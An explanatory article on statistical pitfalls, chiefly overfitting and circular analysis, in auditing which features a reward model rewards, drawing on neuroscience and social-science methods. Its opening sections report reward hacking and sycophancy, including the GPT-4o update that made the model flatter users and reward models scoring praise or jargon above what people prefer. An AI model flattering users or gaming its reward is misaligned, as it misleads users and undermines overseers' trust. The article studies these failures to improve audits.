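# Avoiding overfitting when discovering the features a reward model relies on

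## Reward models and the features found in preference data

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models towards goals that nobody can write down in full. People compare responses, the reward model learns to reproduce their comparisons, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of several stages in current training. Supervised examples teach a model to follow instructions, and automatic checks reward answers that a program can verify. Preferences cover style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

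A reward model outputs a score without the reasons for it. Reward models learn from millions of human judgements and can pick up behaviours that their makers do not fully understand. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about OpenAI's models in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. An audit tries to find out whether high scores come from accuracy, length, flattery or something nobody thought to look for.

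### Training on preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response was preferred. Annotators often rank more than two responses at once, and each ranking is then split into pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

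The usual bridge between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose one response scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the response that scored 1.5, and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other one. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

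This loss does not include the annotators' reasons for their choices, so a reward model can lower it by using any property of the text that helps predict the labels, whether or not the annotators cared about that property. In the standard design, Lambert explains, developers add a small scoring layer to an existing language model, so the reward model also starts with whatever that language model had already learned.

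### Why errors in the scores matter

During reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training therefore optimises for the reward model's errors too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) separates two ways in which overrating a bad response does harm. If the bad response scores above the best one, training can lead the language model straight to it. If it scores above the language model's current average but below the best response, training can still stall near it. Gao and colleagues found that the gap between the reward model's score and true quality widens predictably as optimisation gets stronger. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes this result central to its account of over-optimisation.

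Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A language model that over-optimises gets better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward was the wrong target.

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users had looked good, but no pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy. The company began to withdraw the update three days after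 release. Finding such a tendency in the reward signal before training a language model on it would take much less work than finding it after release.

### Features, codebooks and excess win rates

In a constructed preference pair, a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A is "Blot it, cover it with salt for five minutes, then rinse in cold water." Response B is "Great question! Blot it, then rinse in cold water." An annotator picks A.

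A feature is a property of a response that may affect preference, such as the praise for the question in B or the waiting time given in A. To count features across thousands of responses, an auditor needs a codebook g, which is a rule that turns a text into feature values. For praise, the rule might be "1 if the first sentence compliments the user or the question, otherwise 0", which gives g(A) = 0 and g(B) = 1. Trained people, a language model or a simple pattern search can apply such a rule. The codebook is separate from the description, which states what the feature is supposed to mean. An auditor might describe this feature as "flatters the user", although the rule would miss any flattery in the last sentence. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) similarly defines an attribute as a description in ordinary language together with a classifier that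 decides whether a text fits it.

The excess win rate measures how much more often than chance a response with a feature beats one without it. The auditor takes the pairs in which only one response has the feature, finds the share that response won, and subtracts 50%. The wine-stain pair counts as one loss for praise and one win for waiting times. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset on which developers had trained several widely used reward models. When only one response had list-style structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, an excess win rate of 15.5 points. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, an excess of 4.4 points.

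### Why auditors search for features

There is a good case for auditors to test reward models for biases that are already known. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found new problems, including a bias towards the styles of particular language models.

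But a list contains only the features someone thought of, and some features found in reward models are so odd that few people would think to list them. Wang and colleagues had a language model propose and refine candidate biases, and found that a leading open-weight reward model often gave higher scores to responses with redundant spaces between words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality setting. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without either word. The habit also spread to conversations that did not use the setting.

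A long list of features can also miss what a reward model relies on. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, annotated every response with 84 features in seven groups, including politeness, emotion, complexity and sycophancy. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data and compared how well it predicted each label when the pair of responses was in the training set and when it was not. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the identity of the language model that wrote the response accounted for the results better than any of the seven groups did. The reward model never received this metadata, so it must have picked up the language models' styles from the text.

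An auditor can overfit when searching for features, even if the reward model under audit has not overfitted. Suppose the auditor gives a discovery method a set of labeled preference pairs, and the method returns the features that best separate winners from losers. If the auditor then computes each feature's excess win rate on the same pairs, the test is circular. The method selected these features because they looked related to the labels in this sample, so they will look related again, even if the relation was an accident of which pairs were sampled. The wording of the feature descriptions and the details of the codebook may also reflect the same accidents.

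### Three questions that an audit can ask

Audits also go wrong by answering one question and reporting the answer to another. There are three to keep apart:

- Which features vary between the two responses?
- Which features predict the human labels?
- Which features change the reward model's score?

Finding which features vary between the responses in a pair requires only the texts, not the labels. If no response in the dataset refuses a request, the labels can't reveal a preference about refusals. What varies depends on how the dataset's developers produced the responses. On the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, the competing responses can come from different language models, so a pair can include two models' writing styles. In Community Alignment, a related dataset, all four candidates come from the same model, so such differences in style are mostly absent. *What's In My Human Feedback?*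 (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) calls the features that vary a dataset's "measurable preferences" and the features that predict the labels its "expressed preferences".

Prediction also needs labels, and an auditor may have two sets for the same pairs: the choices people made, and the choices implied by the reward model's scores if the higher-scoring response wins. The auditor can compute an excess win rate with either set. With the reward model's labels, it gives some evidence about whether a feature changes the score, but it doesn't settle the question, because features are often correlated and a feature may go with high scores only because it tends to appear alongside others that raise them. To find out, the auditor has to make a counterfactual rewrite, which is a response edited to add or remove the feature while keeping the rest as close as possible to the original, and compare the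 scores of the two versions.

The answers can come apart completely. Here are invented results for the two features of the wine-stain pair:

| Feature (constructed example) | Excess win rate with human labels | Average change in the reward model's score when a rewrite adds the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a waiting time | +8 points | 0.0 |
| Praises the question | 0 points | +0.6 |

People in this example tend to choose responses that include a waiting time, but the reward model's scores don't depend on waiting times, perhaps because its training pairs contained few practical instructions. An auditor who looked only at human labels would report this feature even though it doesn't affect the scores. Praise doesn't predict what people choose, but it adds 0.6 to the score. By the Bradley–Terry formula, if two responses would otherwise score the same, adding praise to one raises the predicted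 probability that it is preferred from 50% to about 65%. A language model trained with this reward model would learn to praise, and an auditor could not have predicted this from the human labels alone.

Earlier research reviewed by Verhoeven and colleagues found reward models insensitive to features that cause human preference and sensitive to others that do not. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the gap most clearly. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) and collected three human judgements on each of 100 rewritten pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for the human judgements and +0.36 for a reward model's. Jargon had only a slight advantage in the training data, at 54.4%, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority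 on more than half of the rewritten jargon pairs. Similar averages can also hide disagreement. Reward models and people picked the sycophantic version at similar rates but differed on around 40% of the individual pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the extra sensitivity arises because reward models amplify small imbalances in their training labels. That is plausible for jargon, but some of a reward model's preferences may also come from the pretrained model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data with identical settings, starting some from Google's Gemma and others from Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based models did, and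 the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and friendship higher. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. On another dataset, mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. One-word answers are a small part of what a reward model has to score, but the labels cannot explain this difference because they were the same for both groups, and no analysis of the labels alone would have found it.

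### A constructed example: 20,000 pairs and 200 features

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor has 20,000 response pairs, each with its own prompt and one label. The pairs are independent, so knowing one label doesn't help the auditor predict another. Real data often lacks this independence. The comparisons from each InstructGPT ranking were so strongly correlated that, when the developers shuffled them all into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit.

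The auditor also has 200 candidate features, each with a codebook. Every feature is present in exactly one of the two responses in 10% of the pairs. This is within the range for the example features that Movva and colleagues list from real datasets, which occur in 4% to 45% of cases. Each feature's excess win rate is therefore calculated from 2,000 pairs. The other 18,000 are excluded because both responses have the feature or neither does. The two responses in a pair differ on 20 of the 200 features on average, so the same label is used in about 20 estimates.

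With 2,000 pairs, a feature unrelated to the labels should win about 1,000 times, which gives it an excess win rate near zero. A feature that wins 1,100 times has an excess win rate of +5 points, and one that wins 900 times has −5. If chance turns 20 wins into losses, or the reverse, the rate shifts by one point. The auditor does not know how many of the 200 features, if any, have a real connection with the labels.

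## How using the same data twice creates false effects

Suppose none of the 200 features in the constructed example is related to the labels. Each feature then wins or loses each of its 2,000 pairs as if by a coin toss. The auditor calculates the 200 excess win rates and looks for large ones.

### What chance produces among 200 features

Two thousand coin tosses rarely split exactly in half. The standard error of an excess win rate, which is the typical size of the miss due to chance, is

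$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2000}} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 points. By a common convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. Here that takes 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.2 points. A feature passes if it wins at least 1,044 of its 2,000 pairs, or at most 956.

With 200 features that each have a 5% chance of passing, about 10 will pass. Many labels count towards several features, but that doesn't change the average. About five of the 10 will seem to be things annotators like and five things they dislike, and their excess win rates will average about 2.6 points in size. The largest of the 200 is typically about 3.3 points in either direction, or 66 wins more or fewer than expected. A single feature chosen before anyone looked at the labels would differ from expectation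 by that much only about three times in a thousand, but at least one in a list of 200 will do so about half the time.

The auditor now gathers 20,000 new pairs and measures the top feature again. The new estimate is zero on average, because the coin tosses that put the feature at the top don't affect the new ones. Each of the ten significant features has a 5% chance of being significant in the new data, the same as each of the other 190.

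Selection also exaggerates real effects. If a feature truly wins 52% of its pairs, an excess of 2 points, its estimates scatter around 2 with the same standard error of 1.1, and only those beyond 2.2 pass. The auditor therefore notices the feature mainly in samples where chance has pushed its estimate up.

| True excess win rate (constructed example) | Chance of passing p < 0.05 | Average size of the estimate when it passes |
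|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 2.6 points |
| 1 point | 15% | 2.8 points |
| 2 points | 43% | 3.0 points |
| 5 points | 99% | 5.0 points |

Reusing the data barely distorts large effects, so the problem is mainly with small ones. If 10 of the 200 features had a true excess of 2 points and the other 190 had none, about 4 real features and 9 or 10 false ones would pass. Their estimates would average 3.0 and 2.6 points, respectively, so the auditor could not tell them apart by size.

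Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, call this overfitting, meaning that the analyst discovers effects that are present in a particular sample but absent from the population. They write about social science experiments in which the treatment or the outcome is a text, and they stress that overfitting can happen without bad intentions. An auditor who writes a codebook for praise, reads some pairs and then improves the codebook is following good practice, but each version is another opportunity for a false effect to appear by chance. Suppose the auditor tries ten versions of the codebook for each of the 200 features and keeps whichever gives the strongest effect. If the versions behaved independently, about 80 of the 200 features would pass even if none had a real effect. Real versions overlap, so the number would be lower. Egami and colleagues also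 point out that texts leave more room for overfitting than most data because there are so many ways to code them.

Auditors can also lose track of how many analyses they have tried. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022) describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests, until they no longer know which came first.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

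Neuroscientists have had this problem with brain scans. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures activity in about 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers often select the voxels that respond in an interesting way before analysing them further. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined all 134 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis selected voxels and then used the same data to obtain a result that the selection could bias. Another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular analysis, and the distortion may be small.

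It can also be very large. They reanalysed an experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the category of the object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When they put random numbers through the same analysis, they got equivalent accuracy. (Auditors can run a similar check on networks with random weights.)

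The classifier's training and test halves were separate, but the researchers had already used both halves to choose the voxels. Once they selected voxels with data independent of the test half, accuracy fell to chance both on the random numbers and for the judgement task in the brain data. Accuracy for object category in the brain data fell to about 75% but remained significant. The circular analysis had produced accuracies above 90% for both the task and the category, creating a false effect for the task and exaggerating a real one for the category.

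A strict significance test at the selection stage doesn't remove the bias. In simulations, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a region of 100 voxels equally active under conditions A and B, and inactive under C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a rigorous correction for the number of tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. The true difference between A and B was zero, but the second comparison was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, where a valid test would give about 5. Some voxels at the edge of the region had been selected because noise raised their activity under A.

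With preference data, a stricter significance threshold also guards against false effects but makes the exaggeration of real ones worse. An auditor could apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 200 features would then need a p-value below 0.00025, or an excess win rate of about 4.1 points. If no feature has a real effect, the chance that even one passes is at most 5%. But a feature with a true excess of 2 points would pass only about 3% of the time, and when it did, its estimate would average 4.5 points. The correction must also count every test, including those on codebook versions that the auditor tried and dropped.

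Some selection is harmless. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the example of selecting voxels purely by anatomy, such as all those in the amygdala. Noise in the activity measurements doesn't affect where the amygdala is, so it can't affect which voxels the researcher selects. Kriegeskorte and colleagues put the burden of proof on the analyst, who has to show that the selection could not have biased the result, rather than merely fail to see how it would.

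### When the data decide what the features are

Overfitting would be a problem even if the list of features were fixed in advance. Egami and colleagues distinguish it from what they call an identification problem, which arises when the data also determine the list.

They illustrate it with an imaginary experiment on four people. Two of them receive a treatment, and then each person writes about one topic. Persons 1 and 2 write about candidates' morals if they receive the treatment and about taxes if they don't. Persons 3 and 4 write about polarisation with the treatment and immigration without it. The researcher reads the four texts and creates a category for each topic that turns up. There are six ways to choose which two people receive the treatment:

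| Who receives the treatment | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Morals | Morals | Immigration | Immigration | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | Morals | Taxes | Polarisation | Immigration | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | Morals | Taxes | Immigration | Polarisation | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | Taxes | Morals | Polarisation | Immigration | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | Taxes | Morals | Immigration | Polarisation | 4 |
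| 3 and 4 | Taxes | Taxes | Polarisation | Polarisation | 2 |

The number of categories is 2 or 4 depending on the randomisation, and the two assignments that give 2 categories have none in common.

Suppose the researcher wants to estimate the treatment's average effect on writing about morals. The true effect is 50 percentage points, because the treatment moves two of the four people to that topic. If the researcher had chosen the morals category beforehand, they would compare the share of treated people who write about morals with the share of untreated people who do. The estimate would be 100 points in the top row of the table, 50 in each of the next four and 0 in the bottom row. These estimates average to 50, so the method is unbiased, meaning it is right on average.

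A researcher who takes the categories from the texts finds no morals category in the bottom row, so they have no estimate for it and would instead estimate effects on taxes and polarisation. The other five morals estimates average 60, but this average covers only the experiments in which the category happened to turn up. Because the quantity being estimated changes from one draw to the next, it makes no sense to ask whether the method is unbiased or consistent (whether its estimates approach the truth as the sample grows).

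In an appendix to the 2018 preprint of the paper, Egami, Fong and colleagues state the condition formally. They compare the codebook g from one randomisation with the codebook g′ from another. The problem exists if g(y) ≠ g′(y) for some text y that is the same under both randomisations.

In the four-person experiment, the texts are the outcome. In preference data, the responses are the treatment and the labels are the outcome, so the problem arises if different labels would have led to a different codebook. In the constructed wine-stain pair, the annotator chose the response that said to leave the salt on for five minutes. A discovery method that looks for features found only in the chosen response might propose "gives a waiting time". Had the annotator chosen the other response, the method might have proposed "opens warmly" from the same two texts. These differences partly average out over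 thousands of pairs, but the list of features can still change with the labels. An auditor who then reports an excess win rate for "feature 7" can't say what the same procedure would find on average, because feature 7 could be a different feature in another sample.

Egami and colleagues deal with both problems by fixing the codebook on one part of the data and estimating effects on another.

### Where the labels can enter

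Labels can influence the result at four points before the auditor reports an effect:

- They can shape the features themselves, as when an auditor shows a language model winning and losing responses and asks what separates them.
- They can decide which features to keep. *SparseRM* (2025), a method for building small reward models, selects the most prominent features for each direction of preference.
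- They can colour the descriptions, if whoever writes them knows which responses won.
- They can guide the settings, such as how many features to learn, if the auditor tries several and keeps the one that best predicts the labels.

The method of Movva and colleagues lets an auditor find and describe features before using any labels. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and take the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each difference as a few active features out of a larger set. A language model describes each feature from pairs in which it is strongly active. They use the labels only afterward, in a regression that estimates how well each feature predicts preference. They also randomly swap the two responses in each pair. Without the swap, if a dataset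 always listed the preferred response first, the embedding differences would contain label information because they would always be taken in the same order between the preferred and rejected responses.

They chose 32 features, with about four active in each pair, because this gave little redundancy and many features with reliable descriptions. Neither criterion uses the labels. They also report that larger settings predicted preferences hardly any better, but an auditor who chose the settings by that measure would be using the labels.

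If new annotators labeled the same responses, the features and their values would not change, because the autoencoder never used the labels. The excess win rate of feature 12 would still be about the same property. If that property has no connection with the labels, the response that has it wins each pair with probability one half, however complicated the procedure that found the property in the texts. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided the auditor would have reported it whatever its value.

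But that proviso is not enough once the auditor ranks the features by effect. In the constructed example, all 200 codebooks were in place before anyone counted wins, yet the top feature showed a false effect of about 3.3 points. This effect came entirely from picking the largest of 200 estimates, which uses the labels no matter where the features came from. The appendix to the preprint makes the corresponding point about experiments, that assuming the codebook would never change solves the identification problem but not overfitting.

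Even when features are learned without labels, a different sample of responses would give a different codebook, so the results apply to features learned from this sample. The argument for learning without labels is also clearest for human labels, because different annotators might have chosen differently. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so the auditor has to ask what would happen with new pairs rather than new labels.

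The bias from ranking and testing features on the same data depends on how many features compete and how strong the real effects are. To compare their method with another, Movva and colleagues ranked the features in each of five datasets by the size of their regression coefficients and took the top ten from each. Of these 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels. If the ranking and the tests used the same pairs, the number expected by chance depends on all 160 features that competed, 32 in each dataset. About 8 of the 160 would pass by chance, and nearly all of those would rank in a top ten, whereas 50 ordinary tests would give 2.5 significant results by chance. Forty-three is far more than 8, so chance can't explain the list as a whole, although selection may have inflated some of the smaller coefficients.

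Sorting features by their sign has a similar effect. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) divides features into two groups by whether their activity correlates positively or negatively with human preferences. This is a reasonable way to organise a list, but the difference between the groups is not evidence of a real effect, because sorting by sign creates a difference by itself. In the constructed example with no real effects, about 100 features would land in each group, and the average excess win rates would be +0.9 points for the positive group and −0.9 for the negative. An auditor who forgot about the sorting would calculate that each average was about eight standard errors from zero.

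Filtering features without using the labels doesn't create this bias. For example, Movva and colleagues drop features whose descriptions don't match their activity well enough. Like choosing voxels by anatomy, this can change which effects the auditor reports, but it doesn't favour features that correlate with the labels by chance.

### Why a plausible description offers little protection

A sensible description may make an auditor trust a feature more, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence if the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. Suppose the top feature in the constructed example is "gives a waiting time", with an excess win rate of +3.3 points. The auditor could explain that people like instructions they can follow exactly. If chance had produced −3.3 points, the auditor could have explained that people find such precision fussy. Egami and colleagues warn that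 people are good at justifying a codebook after the fact, even when the pattern comes from randomness, and that validation alone may therefore not be enough.

Validation usually checks that the codebook matches the description. A codebook for waiting times could identify every waiting time in the dataset without error, even if waiting times had no effect on preference. All 200 features in the constructed example could have perfect descriptions.

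Movva and colleagues' results give some idea of how easily a feature description can seem to fit. In part of the Community Alignment dataset, annotators explained why they preferred a response. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether any of the four features active in the pair matched the annotator's explanation. At least one matched in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% when the four features were chosen at random from those inactive in the pair. The gap is good evidence that the features capture something real, but in a third of pairs, at least one of four features with no particular bearing on the pair still seemed to explain the choice.

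*SparseRM* lists the top ten features for a test of truthfulness. Four of them relate directly to judging whether statements are correct, such as one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks", and the paper takes this as a sign that the underlying language model has developed internal mechanisms for such judgements. That may be so, but others on the list concern joking and concluding statements. The case would be stronger with a count of how many features out of ten picked at random would have sounded equally relevant, because without one it is hard to judge how impressive four out of ten is.

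Automated auditors write fluent descriptions, but many of their findings fail when tested again. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) tested methods that prompt language models to find unusual behaviours in other models. In its tests on one text task, a method that probes a model with repeated samples produced an average of 7.5 discoveries, of which only 1.45 passed re-verification. *RewardExplainer* (2026) guards against what it calls "merely a plausible post-hoc description" by also testing each candidate explanation on rewritten responses.

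A false finding can recur. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers gave language models a hidden preference for owls or Fanta and had an automated auditor look for it. In roughly 25% of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, it was the auditor's only conclusion. Someone who ran ten sessions would see this bias reported two or three times on average, and could easily mistake that for replication.

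## Methods for discovering features and where each one sees the labels

Some discovery methods need labels to find features, while others find features from the texts alone and use labels only to estimate effects. Using labels during discovery is acceptable if the auditor estimates the effects on data that wasn't used for discovery. Labels help a method focus on features that matter to preference, and a method without them may list many differences that don't matter.

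### Learning features from texts and ratings together

In *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, Fong and Grimmer (2016) wanted to find out which parts of a political candidate's background appeal to voters, without listing the possibilities beforehand. Their method, the supervised Indian buffet process, takes a set of texts with a numerical response to each and returns a list of yes-or-no features for every text. A text can have any number of these features. Topic models, a common alternative, divide each text into shares that add up to one, so more of one topic always means less of another. If texts with more about law get lower ratings, an analyst using a topic model can't tell whether readers disliked the legal material or missed what it replaced.

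The core of the model is

$$z_{ik} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi_k), \qquad X_i \sim N(Z_i A,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad Y_i \sim N(Z_i \beta,\ 1/\tau)$$

Here z<sub>ik</sub> is 1 if text i has feature k and 0 otherwise, and Z<sub>i</sub> lists these values for text i. X<sub>i</sub> is a numerical record of the text's words, and Y<sub>i</sub> is the response to the text. Each feature k has a typical pattern of words, given by a row of A, and shifts the average response by β<sub>k</sub>. Fitting the model means looking for features that explain both the words and the responses.

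The responses therefore affect which texts count as having a feature. Suppose that a feature raises ratings by 0.15 standard deviations, and that the words of one biography imply a 50% probability that the feature is present. The model raises that probability to about 57% if the reader's rating is two standard deviations higher than the other features predict, and lowers it to about 42% if the rating is two standard deviations lower. An analyst who then compared the ratings of texts with and without the feature would find a difference partly because the ratings had helped determine which texts were counted as having it.

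Fong and Grimmer avoid this by using the responses to discover features only in a training set. For the test set, they keep the word patterns learned in training but drop the response term from the calculation, so only a text's words determine which features it has. They then estimate the effects from the test set's responses.

They tried this on 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of congressional candidates, with the names removed. A sample of 1,886 people rated candidates from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), which gave 2,651 ratings for training and 2,652 for testing. Two of the ten features captured military service and raised ratings by 3.2 and 4.0 points. Advanced degrees raised them by 2.4 points, while legal experience and previous political experience each lowered them by about 2.3. The 95% confidence intervals for all five effects excluded zero, whereas chance alone would produce an average of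 about 0.5 such results among ten features. The estimates are imprecise, since the drop for legal experience could be anywhere between 0.3 and 4.3 points. Some features are also hard to name, such as one whose top words include "bronze", "Germany", "Yale", "football" and "maternal".

Fong and Grimmer also used human judgement to choose the codebook. They ran the model many times with different settings, scored the results for coherence, and picked the version with the clearest features. Because they did all this on the training set, their choices could not bias the test-set estimates. An auditor could apply this method to a reward model by using the reward model's scores in place of the ratings.

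### Learning features from the texts alone

The sparse autoencoder of Movva and colleagues learns from embedding differences and never uses the labels. For each pair, it subtracts response B's embedding from response A's, converts the resulting 1,536 numbers into 32 activations, sets most of these to zero, and reconstructs the embedding difference from the rest. It selects which activations to keep across a whole batch of pairs, so a pair whose responses differ in many ways can keep more than the average of four. Training penalises only reconstruction errors, which favours learning kinds of difference that recur across many pairs.

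The sign of an activation indicates which response has the property. In the constructed wine-stain pair, a feature for praise would have a negative activation because the praise is in response B, and a feature for waiting times would have a positive one because the waiting time is in response A. A feature's activation would be zero if neither response had the property.

A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs with large values of that feature. Movva and colleagues repeat this with five samples of pairs and keep the description that best matches the feature's values, a measure they call fidelity. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, only a quarter as many features had descriptions that fit.

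The labels enter in the last step, a separate logistic regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

In this formula, z<sub>j</sub> is the feature's activation and ℓ is the difference in word count between the responses. Without ℓ, any feature that tends to come with length would seem to be preferred, because annotators often prefer longer responses. The coefficient β<sub>j</sub> estimates what the feature adds when the difference in length is held fixed.

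Movva and colleagues also used all the features together to predict the labels. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair won by response A gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen pair won by response B. Guessing gives 0.5. Over five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on the same kind of data.

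On average, the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing, but the share varied widely. It was 93% on LMArena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' answers, and 30% on HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. An auditor who applied the method to HH-RLHF would get a readable list of features that leaves most of the reward model's advantage over guessing unexplained.

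The missing part probably includes features that this kind of codebook can't represent. Embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objective answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The features also don't account for the prompt. When Movva and colleagues predicted HH-RLHF labels from the full embeddings, adding terms for how the response relates to the prompt raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

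### What the effects on win rate mean

Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is easy to mistake for an excess win rate. The change compares pairs in which response A has the feature with pairs in which response B has it. Suppose responses with a feature beat responses without it 60% of the time, an excess win rate of 10 points. Response A then wins 60% of pairs when it has the feature and 40% when B has it, so the reported change is +20 points. Halving the published figure gives the excess win rate, but only approximately, because the published figures also adjust for length.

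| Dataset | Feature | Reported change in win rate | Approximate excess win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | −15.5 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | +9.5 points |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 points | −24 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | −17 points |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 points | +22 points |
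| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | −7 points |
| Reddit | Replies with a joke instead of detailed guidance | +3 points | +1.5 points |

Evidence from outside the regression also supports the refusal effect on LMArena. The feature is strongest in pairs where one response refuses a toxic request and the other complies. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest feature values and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for the version trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. An effect that was only due to chance would not lead to such an improvement.

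The sustainability result may reflect annotators' dislike of irrelevant answers. For example, when a beginner asked for help building a website, the rejected response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because most annotators in Community Alignment placed themselves at the political centre or left. Annotators might prefer responses with the same feature when the user asked about the environment.

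For two datasets, Movva and colleagues also used the labels to choose which pairs to analyse. From Reddit, they kept a pair only if the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. From PRISM, where annotators ranked four responses, they estimated effects using only the best and worst responses. Neither rule creates false effects, because a response with an irrelevant feature is still as likely to win as to lose. But both rules select clear-cut comparisons, so the effects are probably larger than they would be for close ones.

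Because the codebook is learned without the labels, an auditor can reuse it with labels from another source. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares methods of this kind on more than 27,000 pairs, using judgements from people and three language models. Sparse autoencoders produced much more interpretable features than the other methods, and the comparison confirmed that the language models prefer refusals of sensitive requests more often than people do.

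### Did the ranking and the tests use the same pairs?

Keeping labels out of the codebook doesn't prevent the bias that comes from ranking features by effect. To check whether outsiders found the features sensible, Movva and colleagues took the ten features with the largest coefficients in each of five datasets and put each set of ten into a joint regression. Of these 50 features, 47 were significant, and three machine learning researchers then rated them. (The count of 43 out of 50 discussed earlier comes from a different regression, which controlled for length.) If the ranking and the joint regressions used the same pairs, the regressions tested the features on the same labels used to select them.

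Movva and colleagues don't state which pairs they used for either step, though they do specify held-out pairs for checking descriptions and a validation set for comparing different numbers of features. The README for their code, *What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF)*, mentions optional training and validation splits but doesn't specify which one the effect regressions use. Both steps may therefore have used the same data.

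Their appendix has better evidence than the 47. For each of seven datasets, it lists every feature with an adequate description and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of features listed. Over all the datasets, 98 of 160 features pass, and fewer than one would be expected to pass by chance. This count doesn't depend on a split, because the labels weren't used to choose the listed features. It does assume that the pairs are independent, but some datasets contain several pairs from one conversation, which can make weak effects look more certain than they are.

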